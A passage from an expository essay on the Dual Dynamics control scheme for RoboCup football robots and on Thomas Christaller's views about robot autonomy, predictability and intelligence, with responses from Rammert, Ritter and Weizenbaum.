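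The group wrote its behaviors in its own program, the Dual Dynamics Designer. It showed sensors, filters and behaviors as icons, and an engineer clicked on an icon to edit its equations. The program then checked the syntax and looked for circular dependencies, in which two quantities each depend on the other's current value. These dependencies are unavoidable when behaviors influence one another, so the program highlighted them and let the engineer set the order of calculation by arranging the icons from left to right.

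The program used this one model to generate Java code for a simulator, C++ code for the robot and linked pages of documentation. Nobody had to translate a simulated behavior into robot code by hand, which is an error-prone step. The documentation also served the group's ideal of openness, since everyone could look up everyone else's equations.

The group found the simulator invaluable for catching mistakes in the logic of the equations. In 1999 it contained only one robot and a ball in an empty arena, so it could not reproduce a match. By 2001 it could simulate a whole team whose members had different sensors and behaviors. An engineer could also mark the variables that teammates should share, and the Designer generated the program for sending them by radio. Another tool recorded the internal states of simulated and real robots as they played. The software could also include conventional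 controllers, so the team did not have to use DD for everything.

### Noise, speed and obstacles

A football robot sometimes fidgets on the spot although nothing is broken. Bredenfeld and Weigel explained that one behavior may be turning it toward the ball while another turns it away from an obstacle. Designers usually prevented this by making each action last for a minimum time, which slowed the robot's reactions slightly. In DD, the activation equation responded slowly to weak forces, which also helped prevent the fidgeting.

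By 2003 Kobialka and Jaeger were also blending the commands of active behaviors. The robot's speed was the average of the behaviors' output speeds, weighted by their activations, and its direction came from a similar average. Suppose position has an activation of 0.75 and outputs 100 centimeters per second, while kick has an activation of 0.25 and outputs 200. The robot then drives at 125 centimeters per second, and it speeds up smoothly as activation shifts from position to kick.

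Blending commands worked badly for obstacle avoidance, which the team first wrote as an ordinary behavior. The blended commands could still cause collisions, because the average of "turn left" and "turn right" may be "straight ahead", into the obstacle.

The team's solution was to add two behaviors that act after the others have been blended. SlowDown looks for obstacles in front of the robot and sets a maximum speed. TurnAway looks in the direction the robot wants to go and corrects that direction by the formula

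final direction = (d + K·a·t) / (1 + K·a)

Here d is the direction the ordinary behaviors produce, t is the direction TurnAway produces, a is TurnAway's activation and K is a constant. With no obstacle near, a is close to 0 and the robot keeps to d. If K were 9, for example, TurnAway would have nine-tenths of the weight when an obstacle was close enough to bring a to 1.

This solution was sensible, but it moved away from the original design because a later stage changed what the ordinary behaviors had decided, much as one layer in Brooks's robots can override another. The other behaviors still had to take obstacles into account. BehindBall, for instance, switched itself off if the robot was already behind the ball and an obstacle slowed it down.

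Kobialka and Jaeger tested how stably a robot switched between behaviors, using data from a semi-final at the 2002 world championship in Fukuoka, Japan. In 12 minutes of data, they counted 336 changes in which a behavior went from almost off to clearly active or back, while activations switched between rising and falling 1,116 times. They argued that a finite state machine, which jumps from one state to another, would have switched behaviors at each of those 1,116 turning points.

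By that count DD avoided more than two-thirds of the switches. But they didn't run a state machine on the robot, and an engineer could set a minimum time for each state in such a machine, as other teams did for their actions. The figures show that DD filtered out many brief fluctuations in a real match, but not that it did this better than a well-designed alternative or that the robot played better as a result.

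### Results on the field

The team's papers give no match scores or final rankings. RoboCup's list of the top three middle-size teams includes no GMD or AIS team from 2000 to 2008, though one name is missing for 2006. If the semi-final in which Kobialka and Jaeger took measurements was an ordinary knockout match played by their own team, the team must have finished fourth in 2002.

The University of Freiburg's team, CS Freiburg, had won the world title three times by then with a rather different design. Its robots used laser scanners, planned paths around obstacles and sent their observations to a central server, which combined them into a model of the whole field. One behavior at a time controlled the wheels. A cycle from sensing to acting took less than 100 milliseconds on the Freiburg robots and 33 on the AIS robots. Given Freiburg's titles, neither explicit planning nor a shared model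 was probably a serious handicap in robot football. The titles don't settle which control scheme was better, because the robots had different sensors. Kobialka and Jaeger wrote that a laser scanner weighed about 4.5 kilograms and cost over 2,000 euros, and that many teams preferred faster robots with less accurate sensors.

The best documented result for a relative of DD comes from a team at the Free University of Berlin, which extended the scheme. In *FU-Fighters 2000*, Rojas, Behnke and colleagues (2001) reported that the team came second in RoboCup's small-size league. The lower levels of their system controlled single robots, while the upper levels treated the whole team as one individual with the robots as its limbs. The first team level decided which robot should go for the ball.

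The Berlin robots had an easier task in one respect, because a camera above the field tracked the ball and all the players. A PC beside the field calculated the commands and sent them by radio. The result is good evidence that a hierarchy of this kind can coordinate fast play, but little evidence that it can cope with the poor view from a moving robot.

### Sewers and humanoids

The institute's researchers also worked on robots for sewer inspection. One of these, MAKRO, consisted of several wheeled segments connected by joints, so it could bend around corners in a pipe. It was meant to travel without the cable and human operator that a conventional inspection vehicle needs.

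Christaller helped run RoboCup's first humanoid competition, in Fukuoka in June 2002, two weeks before his Stuttgart talk. The *Preface* to the event's proceedings reports around 120,000 visitors to RoboCup that year. The humanoids stood on one leg, walked, took penalty kicks and gave free performances, but didn't play matches.

In *Lessons Learned from Fukuoka 2002 Humanoid League* (2003), Christaller explained how the rules favored autonomy. An external power cord, a computer outside the robot and remote control each carried a factor of 1.2, and the factors multiplied. The organizers multiplied a robot's walking time by the result or divided its penalty score by it. A robot with both a power cord and remote control that walked the course in 100 seconds would get a time of 144 seconds. Christaller thought the factors worked well and needed no change. They were mild, however, since a remote-controlled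 robot could still beat an autonomous one if it took less than five-sixths of the time.

Other rules made allowances for robots that varied greatly in size and could barely walk. The course was five times as long as the robot was tall. The first touch by a human carried a 20-second penalty, the second 40 seconds and the third 60. In the penalty contest, the goalkeeper had to wait five seconds before walking toward the ball, because otherwise the striker had no realistic chance. The ball was so light that small bumps in the floor sent it off course. Nagara, a robot from the Gifu Industries Association in Japan, won the walking contest and the award for best humanoid.

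The organizers changed some rules during the event, and everyone accepted this because it was the first such event. Christaller wanted the team leaders to agree on fixed rules at the start of the next competition, in Padua. Participants suggested that each robot should first show it could walk the opening section of the course.

### Robot football today

Humanoid robots now play matches in teams, and wheeled robots routinely pass the ball. RoboCup scheduled its 2026 championship for Incheon, South Korea, from June 30 to July 6, and still includes a middle-size league. The original goal of beating the human world champions by 2050 is still distant. Control has changed most in the parts that engineers of Christaller's time had to tune by hand. Many teams use neural networks to find the ball and other players in camera images, and some train walking and kicking by trial and error in simulation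 before transferring them to real robots. Programmers still commonly write the rules for which player attacks and which defends.

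## What Christaller said about autonomy and predictability

The football robots were autonomous in the sense that nobody steered them during a match. Outside football, such machines raise the questions of who is responsible for what they do and whether people can predict it. Christaller wrote about robots and human action with seven co-authors. He spoke about prediction on his own behalf, but he was thinking of how people predict one another.

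### Machines that extend what people can do

Christaller, Decker and colleagues (2002), in *Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft*, defined robots as sensorimotor machines that extend the human capacity to act. A sensorimotor machine links sensing with movement. They wrote that robots differ from other machines in having more degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving, such as bending at the elbow) and a larger and more varied range of behavior. All eight authors signed this definition, so it isn't evidence of what Christaller alone thought.

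In his diploma thesis *Robotik und Ethik*, Krüger (2009) presented the definition from Christaller's group as one in scientific use. He also quoted the Association of German Engineers' definition of industrial robots as machines with several axes and freely programmable movements, sometimes guided by sensors. Unlike the engineers' definition, the group's includes the person whose reach the machine extends.

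Degrees of freedom and range of behavior don't always go together. A factory arm with six joints may repeat the same weld all day, while the institute's football robots drove on two wheels and had many behaviors. A machine with more joints isn't necessarily harder to control, either. Rolf Pfeifer, the Zurich researcher who had broken with symbolic AI in the 1980s, demonstrated this with his own hand for the journalist Auf dem Hövel (2002), in *Abenteuer Künstliche Intelligenz*. The human hand, arm and shoulder together have more than 30 degrees of freedom, which Pfeifer called a nightmare for a control engineer. But when he let his hand hang from the wrist and closed it, the shape of the joints brought the five fingertips together without any fine control.

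If a robot extends a person's capacity to act, it seems natural to hold that person responsible for what it does, as with a crane. This inference from the definition works best when the robot does what its user asked. When a robot has learned from its surroundings, the maker, the owner and the people it learned from may all have contributed to a behavior that none of them chose. The group devoted a chapter to the law, but the definition alone doesn't show how to divide the blame.

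### Intelligence as predicting people

In the Stuttgart talk of 2002, which the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung printed, Christaller hypothesized that what people ordinarily call intelligence is the ability to predict human behavior well. He said that two developments in evolution had made this ability necessary.

Christaller described a growing number of possible behaviors. He argued that in animals like us, genes now fix only a disposition toward many behaviors, and individuals fill in the details by adapting and learning. His favorite example was greeting. People seem to have to greet one another when they meet, but they can shake hands, embrace or kneel.

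The other development was the growth of personal relationships. Ants and bees live in what biologists call anonymous societies, where it makes no difference in principle which individuals are present, as long as members can recognize one another by fairly simple signs. In a personal society, the identity of each individual matters a great deal. Christaller used this distinction to argue against AI researchers who thought that robots modeled on ants had social intelligence.

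Christaller asked his audience to imagine cooking with a close friend or a spouse. Most people can picture what the other person is good at, what he or she will do while making a particular dish, and what will go wrong. Christaller couldn't bake, but he watched his wife crack raw eggs on blunt objects and expected bits of shell in the dough. He told this as a joke about men and women and called his expectation a prejudice. His point was that people are well equipped to form such prejudices, which are right often enough to be useful.

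This is a modest standard of prediction. A good cooking partner anticipates the other person's next step but not the exact path of their hand, and is sometimes wrong.

Christaller cited primate researchers who held a similar view, that primates are above all good primatologists. He also mentioned findings that about 60 percent of everyday conversation is gossip. People gossip about those who are absent, and he said the dead are a special case of absent people. He therefore thought telling stories about others had been a precondition for culture and tradition.

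The hypothesis is a plausible explanation of why human intelligence grew, but Christaller was too quick to infer what intelligence is from why it arose. Hands that evolved for climbing can play the piano, and a brain that evolved to predict companions may do much else. Octopuses solve problems even though they live mostly alone. The figure for gossip shows what people like to talk about, but not what their intelligence consists of.

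This definition also fits badly with his view that software alone was a dead end. Language models can sensibly predict what a cook will do about eggshell in the dough, so by this definition they have considerable intelligence without a body. Christaller could reply that predicting a spouse takes years of acquaintance, but a program could also have the information about the spouse that those years provide.

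His football robots did poorly by the same measure. They predicted the ball's path, but when teammates radioed their internal values to one another, no robot had to work out what another was about to do.

### Finding the cause of a fault

Christaller did not tell the Stuttgart audience whether people can predict what an autonomous robot will do. One can only infer an answer from the machines his institute built, and the answer depends on who is making the prediction and what they want to know. An engineer may want to trace a fault to its cause or calculate a movement in advance, while a bystander wants to know whether the robot is about to hit him.

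Dual Dynamics helps most with finding faults. If a robot backs away from the ball while it is charging, the engineer can look up the law for backing off in that mode. Higher levels pass down only activations, so there are fewer places to search. Jaeger's success in finding faults on Black Knight is direct evidence of this, though from a single robot.

The method has limits. Behaviors on the same level can influence one another freely, so two laws that are each sensible may cause problems when combined. Engineers also trace faults after they happen, so they may be able to explain every collision in a match without having foreseen any.

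A robot without a central controller need not be erratic. Auf dem Hövel described six-legged machines, modeled on stick insects, that Holk Cruse and his colleagues built at Bielefeld University. Each leg was connected only to its neighbors and the leg opposite. When one leg lifted, the change in load pulled the others slightly in the direction of travel, and feedback in the joints strengthened the movement. The legs thus coordinated partly through the ground. The machines still needed a central signal to start, stop and set their speed and direction, but nothing in them planned the individual steps.

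A device in Pfeifer's laboratory illustrates the same point more clearly. It had 16 movable tubes, each with a light sensor at the end, and a simple program that registered only how a light source moved. Wherever the researchers put the light, the tubes ended up closer together at the front than at the sides, much as in an insect's eye. Nobody had programmed this arrangement, but anyone who had seen it a few times could predict it.

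### Forecasting exact movements

DD's equations are deterministic, so the same starting values and sensor readings produce the same commands. An engineer still can't calculate a whole match in advance, because nobody knows what the sensor readings will be.

The robot's movement also affects its future sensor readings. The sociologist Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion*, quoted Christaller's group on this "constant interactive coupling" between a system and its environment. Because of this coupling, small errors can grow. If a wheel slips and turns the robot two degrees off course, the robot will be about 10 centimeters from where it should be after three meters. That may be enough for it to brush an opponent and get quite different readings from then on.

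The activation equation of the football robots can make such differences larger or smaller. When an activation is near 0.5, a tiny difference can decide whether the robot kicks. Far from 0.5, the equation damps small disturbances and the behavior stays on or off. An engineer can therefore often predict which behavior will be active a moment later. But in the match data from Fukuoka, some behavior clearly switched on or off about every two seconds, so such a prediction is soon out of date.

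Rammert held that nobody can predict or calculate the future behavior of a robot or software agent with certainty, even though its program is an algorithm. This is clearly true of a robot on a football field but not of all such machines, since a robot in an empty room with a smooth floor may do almost exactly what its simulation did.

### What a bystander can tell

The brain researcher Valentino Braitenberg imagined a simple vehicle with one temperature sensor and one motor. The motor runs fast in warm water and slowly in cold water. Someone who watches the vehicle without knowing how it works will eventually conclude that it likes the cold and avoids the warmth. The lesson, Pfeifer told Auf dem Hövel, is that one can explain the mechanism exactly, but inferring it from the behavior is very hard.

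DD can make this even harder. A bystander who has watched a football robot back off from the ball several times will expect it to do so again, and will be wrong if the robot has changed modes from freeing the ball to charging. The engineer can read the mode from the recorded activations, which the bystander can't see.

Stable modes can also help make a robot predictable. A robot that either attacks or defends is easier to anticipate than one that hesitates between the two, and a spectator who knows football can often guess which it is doing. This is similar to Christaller's kitchen example, in which it is enough to know roughly what the other person is doing.

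But cooking partners have similar bodies and brains. Christaller thought that our brains equip us to imagine what other people will do, but they don't equip us in the same way for a box on wheels. His colleague Helge Ritter said at the congress that people find it much harder to judge how a robot can move when its shape is very different from their own. Even in conversation, people often use a look or a movement of the head to signal that it is the other person's turn to speak. A designer could make up for some of these missing cues with a colored light that shows the robot's current mode. The tests on Black Knight and at Fukuoka didn't involve bystanders, so they give no evidence of how well people could anticipate these robots.

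### Hand-written laws and trained networks

Many engineers now train neural networks to control robots instead of writing out laws for each behavior. Faults are clearly harder to trace in these networks than in DD. A network's response to a pressed bumper may depend on millions of numbers set during training, and no single number represents "charging". When the robot makes a mistake, the engineers usually can't fix it by correcting one line. They change the training examples or the reward, retrain the network and check that they haven't made something else worse.

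DD's advantage is smaller elsewhere. No one can forecast exactly how a trained robot or a DD robot will move, because its movements depend on what it will meet. A bystander can't read either robot's program and has to go by its movements. A robot trained on recordings of people may even be easier to anticipate than one with readable laws, while a robot trained by trial and error may learn an effective but very odd way of walking.

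The comparison also makes DD look better than it should, since its laws were readable partly because they did so little. Jaeger wrote about 50 equations for Black Knight, and nobody has shown that an engineer could still follow several thousand. Trained networks can also take in whole camera images, which DD couldn't, so some of the loss of readability comes from doing a harder job.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

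Rammert wrote that, strictly speaking, an autonomous machine is a contradiction in terms. The philosopher Immanuel Kant attributed autonomy to a free will that obeys only laws it gives itself, while engineers traditionally defined a machine by the movements it is forced to make. Rammert thought that neither extreme describes real people or modern machines, because people depend on others and on what came before, and some machines can vary what they do.

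Rammert proposed a scale of five levels and illustrated most of it with drills. A hand drill is passive. An electric drill is active because it turns by itself at the push of a button. It would be reactive if it detected harder concrete and switched on its hammer action. A tunneling machine would be interactive if it looked for the best route through the rock within limits set by its programmers. At the highest level, a transactive system reflects on its own goals and means and changes them. Rammert thought that so far only human teams did this.

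On this scale, the football robots were at least reactive, and a team whose members coordinated their play came close to the interactive level. The robots did not choose their own aims. The scale is useful because it replaces a vague argument about whether machines are autonomous with questions that an observer can answer. Rammert also noted a 1995 essay in which Christaller discussed mobile robots that try out actions, as an example of how machines might gain shared knowledge of their surroundings by interacting.

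Rammert's main claim was that an action is usually spread over many people and machines. He asked who flies an airliner. The pilot handles the controls, but the co-pilot enters coordinates, the airline chose the route, air traffic controllers correct the altitude, and the autopilot steers for long stretches. Rammert concluded that designers should stop asking whether people or machines are in charge and ask how best to distribute the work among people, machines and programs. He distrusted both engineers who try to automate away every human error and critics who want people to be able to intervene everywhere. To show the problem with the critics' view, he asked readers to imagine an emergency landing brake in an aircraft.

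This describes flying better than the picture of a lone pilot does, but it is less helpful after a crash. Rammert granted that an autopilot has no legal responsibility but called the observation banal. Even so, a court has to decide which of the people involved should pay, and knowing that they all contributed doesn't settle this. The definition from Christaller's group is more helpful here because it at least points to the people whose capacity to act the robot extends.

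### Kurzweil, Moravec and the market

Some writers expected machines to do much more than extend human action. In Rammert's summary, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that artificial intelligence would replace human intelligence as the leader of evolution within the next few decades.

Christaller told the Stuttgart audience that he believed Kurzweil's predictions were wrong, not merely optimistic. He accused both men of confusing technological developments with biological systems and ignoring the many differences between them. He suggested that such claims found a ready audience because of the long tradition of stories about artificial beings, from the golden maidens of the Greek god Hephaestus to science fiction films. He thought hardly anyone in the general public would be surprised if a laboratory really built an intelligent machine.

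Ritter used the history of lighting to explain his own doubts about relying on faster processors. The advances after Edison's light bulb included neon tubes, lasers and light-emitting diodes, which work on quite different principles, although one might have expected only more and bigger bulbs. Ritter expected at least as many surprises on the way to artificial intelligence.

Events since then have supported the optimists more than Christaller or Ritter expected. Much of the progress in AI has come from running larger networks on more processors, though researchers also had to invent new kinds of network and new ways to train them, as Ritter's comparison would suggest. Machines have not taken over the leading role in evolution, but the decades that Kurzweil and Moravec allowed for this have not yet passed. Christaller was right that biological and technical systems differ in many ways, but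 this objection was too general to rule out their forecast. He needed to show which difference would prevent machines from taking over that role.

Ritter was more hopeful about what robots would do for people. He compared markets to habitats where types of robots evolve like species, but much faster. A pipe-cleaning robot can look like a mole and needs little intelligence, because a pipe is a monotonous environment. A toy dog has to respond to people in a friendly way. Since customers pay for abilities that complement or strengthen their own, he thought robots would almost inevitably become our helpers. If they ever had minds, he expected them to help gladly, because everything in their development would favor that trait.

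This puts too much trust in customers. A factory owner may want a machine that replaces workers, not one that helps them, and an army buys weapons to use against people. Buyers can also only reward what they notice, so a robot that merely seems willing may sell as well as one that is. Trusting customers to demand predictability has the same problem, because bystanders would benefit from it but don't buy the robots. Makers and owners have more reason to care about it if the law makes them pay for accidents.

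### Weizenbaum's warning

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA at MIT, also replied to Christaller's talk. He found most of what he had heard interesting and thought most of it true, but he worried about how people were coming to picture themselves. In the extracts of his remarks printed by the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung, he accepted that one can explain a human being as a machine on one level. But he saw a human being as a social creature who is human partly because other humans treat him as human. For this reason, he said, nobody can build a human by assembling machine parts.

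He feared the consequences of forgetting this. Looking back on the second half of the twentieth century, he said that before people could do terrible things to others, they had to convince themselves that their victims weren't human. He thought that if we came to see a person as just another intelligent robot, and a mediocre one, we would become capable of doing almost anything to one another.

Christaller also thought that human intelligence was social, but he meant that it involves predicting other people, a skill a machine might acquire. Weizenbaum meant being treated as human, which depends on what others do and is not a skill. His argument is an odd one against building such machines, because if other people's treatment helps to make someone human, they could in principle treat a machine that way too.

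Weizenbaum's historical warning doesn't depend on that argument. People have often denied the humanity of their victims, but they did so long before robots existed. Whether comparing people to machines makes cruelty easier is a psychological question. Weizenbaum feared that it does, but he offered no evidence.

Weizenbaum was most severe about toy robots that laugh and cry. Ritter had welcomed them because children could practice caring for something without risk to a real baby, an idea Weizenbaum called a catastrophic mistake. Ritter had also said that there was little danger of people seriously confusing machines with humans, and that the next generation would be well able to tell them apart. But a child who knows that a toy is a machine can still get used to looking after something that can't be hurt.
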